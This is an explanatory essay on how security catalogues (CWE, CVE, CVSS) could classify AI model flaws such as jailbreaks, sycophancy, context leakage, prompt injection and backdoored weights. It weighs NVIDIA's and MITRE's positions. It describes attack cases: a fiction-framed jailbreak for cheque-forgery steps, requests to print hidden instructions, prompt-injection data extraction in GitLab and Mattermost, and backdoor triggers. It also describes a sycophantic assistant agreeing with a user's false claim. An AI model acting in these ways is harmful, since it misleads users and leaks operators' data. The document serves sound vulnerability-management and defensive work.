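# Classifying AI model flaws as weaknesses or vulnerabilities

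## How security catalogues separate weaknesses, vulnerabilities and attacks

Security teams track software flaws through two linked public catalogues. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the kinds of mistake that make software and hardware insecure. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) gives an identifier to each publicly disclosed flaw in a particular product. Developers consult CWE to avoid known mistakes, and system administrators follow CVE to learn what to repair.

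Both catalogues were developed around conventional software, where a flaw usually sits in identifiable lines of code. AI models go wrong in other ways, such as when a chatbot produces instructions its developer trained it to refuse, agrees with a user who is plainly mistaken, or reveals text its operator meant to keep hidden. "Flaw" is a neutral word for any such unwanted property before it is classified. Security researchers and AI companies disagree about whether these flaws belong in CWE, in CVE, in a new catalogue or in none. An example unrelated to AI makes the disagreement easier to follow.

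### SQL injection, from weakness to patch

Many programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. *CWE-89* is the entry for SQL injection in CWE, which the American non-profit MITRE manages. One of its examples is a program that lets users search for items they own. The program builds its command by joining fixed text to whatever the user types, so that the database looks for items with that owner and that name. If a user called wiley enters `name' OR 'a'='a`, the first quotation mark ends the item name early and the rest adds an alternative condition, `'a'='a'`. Because that condition is always true, the database returns everybody's items.

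The weakness here is the general mistake of building a database command from outside input without neutralising the characters with a special meaning in SQL. CWE-89 covers that mistake wherever it occurs. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition in a component that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". Those circumstances can include other weaknesses. For example, symlink following (CWE-61), in which an attacker uses a link to steer a program to the wrong file, requires several weaknesses at once, including predictable names and loose permissions. Removing any one of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk.

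A program can also contain the mistake but be safe, for instance because no input ever reaches the faulty line. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, found CWE's specification ambiguous on whether such a program still has an instance of the weakness. They also thought MITRE used "weakness" a little inconsistently, and in a sense close to what other bodies mean by "vulnerability". The boundary between the two terms was never as clear as the separate catalogues suggest.

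A vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a particular product that someone can exploit to cause a security harm. On 20 May 2026, Drupal (2026), the project behind a widely used system for building websites, disclosed a vulnerability in the layer of its core code that is supposed to clean database queries and so prevent SQL injection. An attacker could send specially crafted requests to inject commands of their choice on sites that used PostgreSQL, one of several databases that Drupal supports. The vulnerability's identifier is CVE-2026-9082, and its type of weakness is recorded as CWE-89.

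Spring and colleagues call each website running an affected version an instance of the vulnerable product. One CVE identifier covers all of these instances, and one CWE entry covers many CVE identifiers. The page for CWE-89 in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, part of a public vulnerability database, shows 29,829 entries that refer to SQL injection, including GitHub advisories as well as CVE records.

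The attack is what an adversary does to exploit the vulnerability. In the worked example, it is the string that wiley types. MITRE also gives a variation that deletes the items instead of listing them, which works on databases that accept several commands at once. MITRE keeps common methods of attack in a separate catalogue, the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC). In everyday speech, people use "SQL injection" for both the mistake and its exploitation. MITRE formally titles CWE-89 "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command ('SQL Injection')", putting the everyday term in brackets after the description of the mistake. It describes that term as a common attack-oriented phrase.

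The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams publishes the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The score depends on judgements about whether an attacker can work over a network, how complicated the attack is, and whether it requires an account or some action by a victim. It also depends on the damage to confidentiality (who can read data), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether the system keeps working).

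The Drupal case shows how much those judgements can change a score. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-9082* (2026) includes a score of 6.5, based on limited damage to confidentiality and integrity and none to availability. The score in OSV's *CVE-2026-9082* (2026) is 9.8, with all three kinds of damage rated high. Both scores use the same judgements about access, so the gap of more than three points comes entirely from different judgements about the flaw's consequences.

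Drupal released the patch with its announcement, as new versions for each supported branch (10.6.9 and 11.3.10, for example). Drupal's advisory rated exploitation as theoretical on 20 May, but by 23 May the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had marked it as active, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-9082* (2026).

A patch repairs one product, but the same weakness can still appear in others. To prevent SQL injection in general, MITRE recommends parameterised queries, in which the program passes the command and the user's text separately so that the database cannot treat the text as part of the command. Programmers have had this remedy for many years, but SQL injection still came second in the 2025 ranking of the most dangerous software weaknesses, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*.

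### Who runs the catalogues

The first CVE identifiers date from 1999, and the catalogue held about 140,000 entries by August 2020, according to Spring and colleagues. CWE grew out of an attempt to learn from CVE entries. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* reports that researchers sorted more than 1,500 CVE records into roughly 290 recurring types, in a list called PLOVER. The first public draft of CWE followed in March 2006. The current version, 5.0, dates from 28 October 2026 and contains 956 weaknesses, some of them specific to AI products, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). CISA sponsors CWE, and MITRE manages it through a federally sponsored institute that MITRE operates.

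CVE has a more distributed structure. A board approves its rules. According to Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, MITRE acts as its secretariat, and two top-level authorities, CISA and MITRE, sit beneath the board. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) do most of the daily work. These are organisations permitted to assign identifiers and publish records within an agreed scope. Many CNAs are suppliers that cover their own products. Drupal, for example, assigned the identifier for its own SQL injection flaw. Others are research groups, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties.

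This arrangement gives suppliers considerable say over what enters the catalogue. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require whoever reports a flaw to first approach the CNA with the most appropriate scope, which is often the supplier. But if the supplier declines to assign an identifier for a publicly disclosed flaw, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it directs another CNA to assign the identifier. Anyone who disagrees with the outcome can open a dispute.

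The choice of which AI flaws receive CVE identifiers has practical effects because security scanners and US agencies rely on these identifiers. According to Spring and colleagues, commercial scanners detect which version of a product a machine is running and look up the CVE identifiers for that version. The US National Vulnerability Database requires a CVE identifier for every entry, and when federal rules tell agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, officials usually take "known" to mean "in that database". A flaw without an identifier can therefore be overlooked, even when everyone agrees that it is real.

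### Levels of abstraction and mapping labels

CWE arranges its weaknesses from general to specific. MITRE measures specificity by counting the dimensions an entry specifies: the behaviour at fault, the resource involved, a property of that resource, the technology and the programming language. SQL injection is at the third of four levels. The class, base and variant entries below belong to one line of descent, while the pillar comes from another part of the catalogue.

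| Level | What an entry at this level describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A mistake in its most abstract form | CWE-682, Incorrect Calculation |
| Class | A mistake described without tying it to a language or technology | CWE-943, Improper Neutralization of Special Elements in Data Query Logic |
| Base | A mistake with enough detail to suggest how to detect and prevent it | CWE-89, SQL injection |
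| Variant | A mistake in a certain type of product, language or technology | CWE-564, SQL injection through Hibernate, a Java database library |

Each entry also has a label showing whether analysts should match real vulnerabilities to it. Risk Based Prioritization, a community guide, lists four labels: allowed, allowed with careful review, discouraged and prohibited. CWE-89 is allowed, while MITRE's *SFP Secondary Cluster* on faulty pointer use is prohibited. The cluster is a grouping, a set of related weaknesses that describes no mistake itself. MITRE called groupings "categories" until version 5.0, but users kept confusing them with classes. The guide advises analysts to choose a base or variant wherever they can, because a more general entry gives developers little idea of what to fix.

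The labels matter for any new kind of flaw because a CNA has to state the type or cause of each vulnerability it records, and the CVE Program recommends using CWE entries to do so. If CWE has only a broad or ill-fitting entry, the CNA can still publish a record, but developers will learn less from it. A shortage of good CWE entries is a separate problem from a refusal to assign CVE identifiers, and solving one would not solve the other.

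### What counts as a vulnerability

When Spring and colleagues examined the CVE Program's rules in 2020, the programme disclaimed any strict definition of a vulnerability and left most decisions to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). The rules now contain a two-part definition. The first part covers any case in which someone can exploit one or more of a product's weaknesses and so harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second covers "conditions or behaviors" that let someone break a security policy, whether or not anybody has spelled that policy out. The August 2026 revision kept the definition's wording from the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024).

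The two parts of the definition seem to come from different traditions. MITRE's CWE glossary defines a vulnerability in terms that closely resemble the first part and do not mention policy. The second part matches, word for word, a definition that Spring and colleagues take from the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established body that helps researchers and suppliers handle vulnerabilities.

The difference between the two parts of the definition hardly matters for SQL injection, because when wiley reads other people's items, he both harms confidentiality and breaks the rule that users may see only what they own. It matters when somebody breaks a rule without an obvious loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition has no "and" or "or" at the semicolon, so the second part could restate the first, add a condition to it or offer an alternative. Under a neighbouring rule,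 CNAs should not treat a condition as a vulnerability unless it leads to a security impact, and the examples of such an impact include an attacker gaining access, a system becoming less available, "or another violation of security policy". On that reading, breaking a security policy is itself a security impact, which is good but not conclusive evidence that the second part is sufficient on its own.

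MITRE defines a security policy as the set of valid behaviours, properties and resources in the operation of a product, and adds that the policy is generally implicit in the code or in the programmer's assumptions. In the SQL example, the rule that users may see only their own items is part of the policy even if nobody at the imaginary company wrote it down. This broad definition is useful for ordinary software, where most people would agree on what the programmer assumed. It is harder to apply to an AI model. Developers train models to refuse some requests and publish documents on how the models should behave, but people can reasonably disagree about which of those expectations concern security.

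Several other parts of the CVE Program's rules bear on the same question, and they pull in different directions:

- A CNA must not make the type of technology the sole basis for its decision, and the examples given include artificial intelligence and machine learning.
- If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, CNAs should agree.
- If a CNA cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should err on the side of assigning an identifier.
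- CNAs should not count the ability to get around an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability, unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability.

Under the rule on technology, a CNA cannot reject a report merely because it concerns AI, but the report must still satisfy the definition of a vulnerability. For flaws in a model's behaviour, the exception for imperfect defences may matter as much as the definition.

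### The layers of an AI product

CVE attaches identifiers to products, and an AI product has several layers. In a bank's customer chat assistant, for example, the bottom layer is the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model turns input into output. A serving framework loads the weights onto hardware and handles requests. Above it, the application combines a customer's message with hidden instructions and account records, sends the result to the model and acts on the reply. The deployment is the bank's own installation, with its users, data and permissions. One company might train the weights, a second maintain the framework and a third write the application.

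Flaws in conventional code at any of these layers fit easily into the existing catalogues. Spring and colleagues give the example of memory errors in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, which receive CVE identifiers like errors in any other library. The trained model is more difficult, and they treat it as a separate object. As a thought experiment, they ask what would happen if its flaws received identifiers too. A model-level flaw is one that comes from the trained model's behaviour and not from the code around it.

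Thousands of applications may use the same model, so cataloguers must also decide how many identifiers to assign to a flaw in it. The CVE Program has a rule for products that inherit a vulnerability by using another product's functionality or specification. If that functionality or specification can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely receives its own identifier. If it can't, a single identifier covers them all. Spring and colleagues give the example of Transport Layer Security, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A flaw in the protocol affects every program that implements it, and using one identifier makes clear that the protocol's designers are responsible for the repair. For AI, the corresponding question is whether developers can build a secure application on a model with a given flaw.

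Three flaws will serve as test cases, and the bank's assistant can illustrate each of them.

**Jailbreakability** is a model's tendency, when asked in certain ways, to produce output that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, the assistant declines to tell a customer how to forge a cheque, but writes out the steps when the customer asks for a crime novel scene in which a forger explains the method in detail. The second request is the attack, usually called a jailbreak, and jailbreakability is the condition that lets it work.

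**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. For example, a customer says that closing a savings account early costs nothing, and the assistant agrees even though it has been given the bank's terms, which include a penalty for early closure. The customer loses money, and no attacker is involved.

**Context leakage** occurs when a model discloses material from its context, or working input, to someone not entitled to it. For example, a customer asks the bank's assistant to repeat everything that came before the conversation, and it prints the bank's hidden instructions, including the largest refund it may offer without staff approval. In a worse case, it prints details from another customer's account.

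There are three main positions on how to record flaws in AI models. The first is that CVE identifiers belong on applications, where a flaw can give an attacker access to real data or actions, and not on the models inside them. The second is that AI systems are software, so the existing definitions and catalogues already fit them, and CWE only needs new entries where it has gaps. The third is that flaws in trained models differ too much from coding mistakes for either catalogue to describe them well, so they need a scheme of their own.

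## The case for giving identifiers to applications and not to models

People who hold the first position accept that AI models go wrong in ways attackers can exploit, but they disagree with the other camps about where to record the problem. A model's weights do nothing until a framework loads them and an application supplies input, so an attacker who wants data or access has to go through that software. The most detailed statement of this view is *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, by NVIDIA, a chip maker that also maintains software for serving models. NVIDIA would assign CVE identifiers to frameworks and applications, which developers can patch, and almost never to weights.

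According to NVIDIA, most proposals to give a model an identifier describe one of three things. Some describe an ordinary bug in the software around the model, such as careless handling of user sessions, and NVIDIA would assign the identifier to that software. Others describe tampering before the model reached its user, such as altered weights or poisoned training data. NVIDIA would leave these to supply-chain security, which checks where files come from and whether anyone has changed them. The rest describe statistical behaviour, such as bias, memorised training data or sensitivity to carefully altered inputs. NVIDIA regards these as inherent properties of models and expects application designers to work around them.

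The approach worked well for a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss bugs. The flaw let an attacker use prompt injection (text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction) to extract the contents of a private discussion. The CVE record, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, lists GitLab as the affected product and 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 as the releases that fix the flaw, so an administrator who reads it knows what to install. A record against the language model inside GitLab would have been less useful, since other applications built on the same model may have no private discussions to expose.

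### The database analogy and the two questions

NVIDIA compares a model under attack to the database in a blind SQL injection. The application never displays the stolen data, so the attacker injects yes-or-no questions, such as whether a password begins with A, and watches whether the page responds differently. With enough questions, the attacker can extract the secret one bit at a time. The database answers every query correctly, and the application is at fault because it let an outsider compose queries. NVIDIA argues that a model under attack is likewise working as designed, and that the fault lies with an application that fails to control access or detect hostile queries.

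Security teams already assign identifiers for SQL injection flaws to the application rather than the database. For example, the identifier for the Drupal flaw names Drupal, not PostgreSQL, as the faulty product.

The analogy is imperfect, though. Programmers can use parameterised queries to keep outside text apart from database commands, but language models have no equally dependable separation because they read the developer's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence. This matters because the CVE Program's rule on inherited vulnerabilities depends on whether there is a secure way to use the underlying product. Application developers can still protect against harm in other ways, for instance by keeping private data away from the model or requiring a person to approve its actions. NVIDIA's analogy therefore works better where an application can limit the harm whatever the model produces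 than where the output itself is the harm.

To decide individual cases, NVIDIA asks two questions:

1. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it, or would the record only restate an attack that works on all models?

NVIDIA answers no to both questions in almost all cases. The first is whether a vulnerability exists, and the second is whether a record of it would be worth having. For a given flaw, the answer could be yes to either question and no to the other.

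### How NVIDIA classifies particular attacks

Malicious model files are the clearest case for NVIDIA's position. Some developers distribute models in pickle, a Python format that can contain commands that run when the file is opened. An attacker can use such a file to run code on the machine of anyone who loads it. The *Security Advisory* page of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, includes an October 2025 example from Keras, a library for building models. One Keras component loaded model data without restricting the file to weights, so a crafted file could run an attacker's code. NVIDIA points out that converting a model to a safer format or switching frameworks removes this risk. Neither fix requires changing the weights, so the fault isn't in them.

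In weight extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to reconstruct some of its weights or copy its behaviour. NVIDIA almost always blames unrestricted queries or overly detailed output, such as the raw scores that a language model gives to each candidate for the next word. The operator can limit queries and withhold the scores without changing the model, so blaming the service is reasonable. NVIDIA gives the same verdict on memorised training data, even though one of the remedies it suggests, differential privacy, usually changes how the developer trains the model.

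Adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to make a model go wrong, are a harder case for NVIDIA. For example, an attacker might change a picture of a stop sign so slightly that no person would notice, but a vision model would label it a speed limit sign. NVIDIA includes jailbreaks in this group. It concludes that the model applies its parameters as trained, while the application fails to detect or contain the hostile input.

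But any detector of hostile inputs is likely to miss some. NVIDIA attributes the flaw to the application instead of the model, but the CVE Program's exception for imperfect defences may exclude it there too. If a customer persuaded the bank's assistant to explain cheque forgery, and nothing else went wrong, the flaw would probably get no identifier at all. OpenAI (2025) reaches a similar result more directly by excluding jailbreaks and other model behaviour from its CVE policy.

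### The exception for backdoored weights

NVIDIA allows one narrow exception, accepting that a deliberately backdoored model may warrant a CVE identifier. An attacker can implant a backdoor by adding malicious examples to the training data. A backdoored image classifier, for example, might work normally until a picture contains a hidden trigger, and then give the wrong label. NVIDIA still thinks that checking the origin and authenticity of data is often a better response than assigning an identifier.

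The two questions explain why NVIDIA makes this exception. Someone has corrupted the model's intended function, and the corruption is in a particular set of weights. A record could name those weights so that users could check whether they have them and replace them. The CVE Program's rules also allow, but don't require, CNAs to treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability, and they give backdoors as an example.

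The exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of NVIDIA's argument. NVIDIA says that vulnerabilities are in the surrounding code and not in static weight files, but a backdoored model is a static weight file, and the code around it may be faultless. A backdoored model also applies its parameters exactly as trained. If that is a reason not to give identifiers to models that can be jailbroken, it is also a reason not to give them to models with hidden triggers. NVIDIA could answer that the developer never intended the backdoor, but developers don't intend jailbreaks to work either. The second question provides a better distinction, because users can get rid of a backdoor by replacing one compromised file but can't get rid of jailbreaks by switching to another model.

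### The CVE Program's guidance on AI

The CVE Program has moved towards a similar view, but more tentatively. In October 2024 it presented its revised rules to CNAs as neutral about technology, a change its workshop notes describe as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" (CVE Program, 2024). Two months later, a Board member called for guidelines on AI, warning that outside organisations might otherwise shape what CVE covered (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Notes*, 2024).

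The programme's AI Working Group was already studying the question and had surveyed its members on which AI cases should receive identifiers. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) describe the results as "surprisingly mixed". The group was also still trying to settle what basic terms such as "model" and "system" meant.

Board members wanted to gather reactions through a blog post before issuing formal guidance, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 8 January. The post, *CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities*, appeared on 18 February 2025. The CVE Program's minutes for the following day show the group seeking comments from CNAs and other AI groups, so the post was part of a consultation and did not change the rules.

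According to the CVE Program's minutes for 1 October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The draft focused on prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files, and it aimed to clarify when flaws in AI systems should receive identifiers. The group told the Board that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models. That claim supports NVIDIA's advice to look at the application first, but it is about how often each kind of problem occurs, so a CNA could accept it and still assign an identifier to a model. The Board also discussed the need to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits.

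The CVE Program does not appear to have published the playbook since then. In April 2026 MITRE added an AI category to CWE, *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, which refers readers to the February 2025 post. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI that July, but it was about using AI to find bugs in software.

Keller reports in *No CVE, no problem?*, an article for the security company Zafran, that one of the working group's early conclusions was to distinguish between two kinds of prompt injection. If the attacker has essentially just evaded detection, the case generally should not receive an identifier. If the attack leads to a classic security failure, such as exposing personal data or hidden functions, it can receive one. Persuading the bank's assistant to explain cheque forgery would resemble the first kind, while making it print another customer's account details would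 belong to the second, as the GitLab flaw does.

The CVE Program's rules on imperfect defences and security impact support both halves of this distinction, but it is less clear that the rule on defences was meant to cover a model's trained refusals. That rule refers to "detection or exploit mitigation techniques", which naturally describes an antivirus scanner that adds protection to another program, whereas a refusal may be the only thing preventing the forbidden output. A CNA would also have to judge how often refusals can fail before they count as fundamentally ineffective, at which point the rule would no longer apply.

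### Whether a model that performs as trained can break a policy

NVIDIA says that statistical behaviours are not vulnerabilities under the CVE definition, but it paraphrases that definition too narrowly. In its version, a vulnerability is a weakness that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The actual definition requires a negative impact on one of these and does not mention guarantees. Under NVIDIA's version, a supplier could keep its product's flaws from counting as vulnerabilities by guaranteeing nothing.

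NVIDIA also omits the second part of the definition, about violations of a security policy. That part covers "behaviors", a natural word for what a trained model does, and includes implicit policies. Spring and colleagues examined the CVE Program's earlier guidance and concluded that CNAs could treat flaws in machine-learning algorithms as vulnerabilities without changing the wording. They also considered a trained model "fairly clearly a product".

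Another problem with the argument that a model performs as trained is that every program does what its code specifies. The search page that wiley attacked worked exactly as its programmer had written it, and nobody would accept this as a defence. The test is whether the program allowed something its owner wanted to prevent.

The same comparison applies to a model. Training does not always produce the behaviour a developer wants. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests about cheque forgery, but it answers one disguised as fiction, its output follows from its parameters but violates the developer's policy. CNAs have also assigned identifiers to processors that worked as designed but leaked secrets through speculative execution.

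The answer to NVIDIA's first question should therefore be yes more often than NVIDIA allows. Some cases will remain doubtful because the broken rule may not concern security. An explanation of cheque forgery, for example, gives the customer no access to the bank's systems or data, so the bank could reasonably regard the rule against providing it as a rule about content.

### Whether a record for a model would be useful

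NVIDIA's second question is harder to answer. If a CNA decided that jailbreakability did break a security policy, it would have to list nearly every chat model as an affected product, and it could not name a version that fixed the problem. Security scanners that used the record would alert almost every company with a chatbot, and none of those companies could clear the alert by installing an update.

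Records for model flaws would take up time that security teams need for other work. In its podcast episode *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?*, StackAware opposes CISA's suggestion that AI engineers track flaws in models with something like CVE. StackAware argues that CVE records already create a lot of noise, and that AI systems would make this worse because they do not behave the same way every time. Some participants in the July 2026 forum have since reported that AI tools increased the number of vulnerability reports they received tenfold or more, and many described checking and sorting the reports as the main bottleneck.

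The CVE Program has itself adopted a test of usefulness in one setting. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions for AI companies that want to assign identifiers to the bugs they discover. Under these conditions, companies should not assign an identifier to a bug if untrusted input can reach it only in an installation that is unsupported or has little relevance to real-world security.

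The general rules are less demanding. Under them, CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available, and a CNA that cannot decide whether to assign one should do so, because it lets people identify and discuss the issue. At the 2026 forum, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security similarly described CVE as a naming system and argued that growth in the catalogue was no reason for panic. The lack of a patch is therefore a weak objection to giving models identifiers.

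A better objection is that a flaw may be universal. The rule on inherited vulnerabilities would allow a CNA to cover an unavoidable flaw with a single identifier, so a universal flaw would not necessarily produce thousands of records. But a single record about language models being jailbreakable would describe a type of flaw found in many products, which is what CWE entries are for. The universality raised in NVIDIA's second question is therefore a good reason to record such behaviours as weaknesses. NVIDIA doesn't propose this, and instead recommends access controls, monitoring and supply-chain checks.

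Another problem with giving each jailbreak its own record is that every round of training could lead to a new one. A developer who trains a model to resist one wording may leave it open to others, and the CVE Program allows CNAs to assign a new identifier to a flaw that remains after an incomplete fix.

Leaving flaws out of the catalogue also has drawbacks. Keller warns that findings about AI end up scattered across blogs, code repositories and company advisories, where researchers use different names for the same problem. Scanners have no catalogue entries to check against, and security teams may overlook flaws that affect them. He advises companies to keep their own registers of AI flaws. This helps those companies but does not give everyone a common name for each flaw.

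Some model-level flaws may also be specific enough to pass NVIDIA's second test without being deliberate backdoors. For example, one version of a model might print its hidden instructions whenever a user types a particular string, until the developer removes this behaviour in the next version. The flaw would belong to a named release, and companies could fix it by upgrading. A single identifier for the model could be used to alert all of them, whereas NVIDIA's approach would require somebody to find and report the problem in each application. NVIDIA could reply that application developers should not put secrets in hidden instructions. That is good advice, but it would not help a company find out whether an application it already uses contains the faulty version.

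## The case that AI systems are software and fit the existing scheme

NVIDIA's argument depends on separating a model from the software around it. People who hold the second position regard the two as parts of one software system. If that system behaves insecurely, they see no need for new definitions just because the cause is in the trained weights.

### AI as a type of software

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (2023), Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring described AI as "a type of software system" and argued that its engineers should follow the same basic security practices as other software engineers. Lai was then the AI security lead at CISA. Spring, a senior technical adviser there, was also the lead author of *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*.

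They wanted AI engineers to adopt vulnerability identifiers such as CVE IDs, and companies to list models and the data behind them in software bills of materials, which are inventories of a product's components. The two proposals support each other, since an identifier for a faulty model is of little use to a company that doesn't know which of its applications contain that model.

Lai and Spring also think that problems specific to AI matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure. An attacker who wants to change a model's output can craft a misleading input, but can also break into the machine that runs the model, and attackers already have well-practised ways of doing that. Lai and Spring accept that inputs that make a model misclassify an image are "practically different" from ordinary failures to check input, "even if they're conceptually similar". The concession matters because,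 although conceptual similarity may justify using the same catalogue, developers also consult CWE for remedies, which depend on the practical differences.

MITRE makes a more theoretical argument in *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a collection of entries it added to CWE in April 2026. A trained model blurs the distinction between control (the instructions a program follows) and data (the material it works on), because the model's behaviour comes from numbers that training has derived from data. MITRE thinks this distinction matters less for CWE than AI researchers suppose, because CWE defines most weaknesses by potentially insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour comes from the design, the code, the configuration or, as in machine learning, the data.

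MITRE lists Lai and Spring's article as a reference for the collection, along with a talk Spring gave in April 2026 at VulnCon, a vulnerability management conference. The talk's title, "AI Systems Are Software Systems", repeats the article's claim.

This reasoning also answers NVIDIA's point that a model under attack applies its parameters as trained. It allows CWE to include model-level flaws, but it does not establish which behaviours are insecure and therefore which flaws belong there.

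### Applying the CVE rules to a training method

Spring and his co-authors had already applied the existing rules to a difficult case. In 2020 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published a note, VU#425163, warning that attackers could make classifiers trained by gradient descent give wrong answers of the attackers' choosing. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors on training examples, and developers use it for almost all modern neural networks. CERT/CC tracked the problem under its own identifier and did not assign a CVE identifier.

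Spring and colleagues asked whether the CVE Program's rules at the time would have justified a CVE ID for the flaw. They first needed a security policy that the attack violated, and suggested using a maximum acceptable error rate. A classifier might make few mistakes on ordinary inputs, but an attacker who can supply rare inputs at will can push its error rate above that limit. They also thought the flaw would probably affect security in at least some products.

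Spring and colleagues then considered how many identifiers the flaw would need. Programmers know how to allow for the small rounding errors computers make with decimal numbers, so each program that fails to allow for them has its own vulnerability. But nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so under the rule on inherited vulnerabilities, a single identifier would cover the method and everything built with it. The cryptographic algorithm MD5 had set a precedent by receiving its own CVE identifier. They concluded that, by the letter of the rules, the flaw seemed to qualify for one too.

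Even so, several of them and several of CERT/CC's analysts preferred to treat it as a weakness, for three reasons. First, nobody owns gradient descent, so nobody is clearly responsible for repairing it. Second, many organisations require their staff to fix anything with a CVE identifier promptly, but the only known remedy was to surround the model with several layers of protection. Third, attackers cannot reach the inputs of every trained model, so using gradient descent doesn't always make a product exploitable. The third reason is the best because it follows from the definition of a weakness. The other two are closer to NVIDIA's question about whether a record would be useful.

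The flaw was also hard to score. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, which can be very bad for a method used in so many products. For example, a misclassification could make a self-driving car change lanes and crash. Spring and colleagues arrived at the maximum score of 10.0, even after assuming no loss of confidentiality. They doubted that this score was reasonable and suspected that CVSS was unsuited to such flaws.

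In a second thought experiment, they assigned the identifier to particular trained models instead of the training method. Other researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two well-known models for detecting people in images. A record about gradient descent could contain only general advice, but a record about those models could contain specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to produce than a printed one.

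Spring and colleagues estimated that records for models would add no more than several hundred identifiers a year to the roughly 20,000 that CNAs then assigned. That estimate predates today's chatbots and may be much too low. They also believed that an attacker could defeat any trained model whose defences were known, so every new release would have at least one unresolved identifier. They saw some value in this as a warning to users, but worried that it might lead researchers to stop sharing their models.

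### The four entries specific to AI

In 2020, CWE had only one entry on attacks against machine learning. Spring and colleagues compared CWE with a list of 11 ways attackers can make machine learning systems fail, which came from a project led by Microsoft and Harvard. They concluded that CWE needed at least 10 more entries. By April 2026, CWE had a total of four entries specific to AI.

| Entry | What "the product" is | What is wrong with it |
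|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039, adversarial inputs | Software that uses machine learning or a similar mechanism to recognise images, sounds or other complex inputs | It does not properly detect or handle inputs altered to cause a wrong identification |
| CWE-1426, unvalidated generative output | Software that calls on a generative model | It does not adequately check the output against the intended security, content or privacy policy |
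| CWE-1427, prompt injection | Software that uses outside data to build prompts for a language model | It builds them so that the model fails to tell a user's input from the developer's instructions |
| CWE-1434, unsafe inference settings | Software with a component that relies on a generative model | Its settings produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs |

Of the four entries, CWE-1039 most easily covers a flaw in the model itself. MITRE defines the product as something that contains the recognition mechanism, so a developer could repair the product by retraining the model or by placing a detector in front of it. Spring and colleagues thought a specific model, or even a specific algorithm, could be an example of this weakness. But CWE-1039 is a class, which is more general than the other three, so developers can expect less detailed help from it.

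CWE-1426 places the fault outside the model, in the use of its outputs without checking them. MITRE describes the model as a component whose behaviour and outputs "cannot be directly controlled". According to the copy of the entry in CVE Find's *Détail du CWE-1426* (2024), developers may rely too heavily on input filters and on model alignment (training a model to behave as intended). If the bank's assistant explained how to forge a cheque, the weakness under CWE-1426 would be the bank's failure to catch the answer, and the bank should have expected the model's failure to refuse.

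MITRE labels *CWE-1426* "discouraged", but some analysts have matched real vulnerabilities to it. GCVE's *CWE-1426* lists three vulnerabilities under the entry, one of them in the programming tools GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. GCVE also links the entry to a flaw in Mattermost, a workplace messaging product. Mattermost's AI plugin did not restrict which internet domains the model could contact, so a user could extract data from another server through prompt injection. The plugin's developers could add that restriction without retraining the model.

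It is less clear where the fault lies in CWE-1427. MITRE illustrates the entry with a program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. The program's prompt includes whatever the user types, so a user can add an instruction to write a pirate's haiku about a parrot. MITRE suggests accepting only text in the form of a CWE number. This ordinary input check works because the program needs only two short codes. The bank's assistant has to accept whole sentences from customers, so the same repair would make it useless.

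MITRE also lists training that doesn't account for malicious inputs as a possible cause, and further training as one of the remedies. Some of the causes and remedies therefore lie with the model's developer, even though the entry's title is about how an application builds its prompts.

In another example of context leakage from the same entry, an assistant that tells jokes has a secret token in its hidden instructions and reveals it when a user asks. MITRE first suggests adding an instruction to refuse such requests, then recommends keeping secrets out of the instructions, since a model may return anything it receives. The second remedy is much more dependable, and it again places responsibility on the application.

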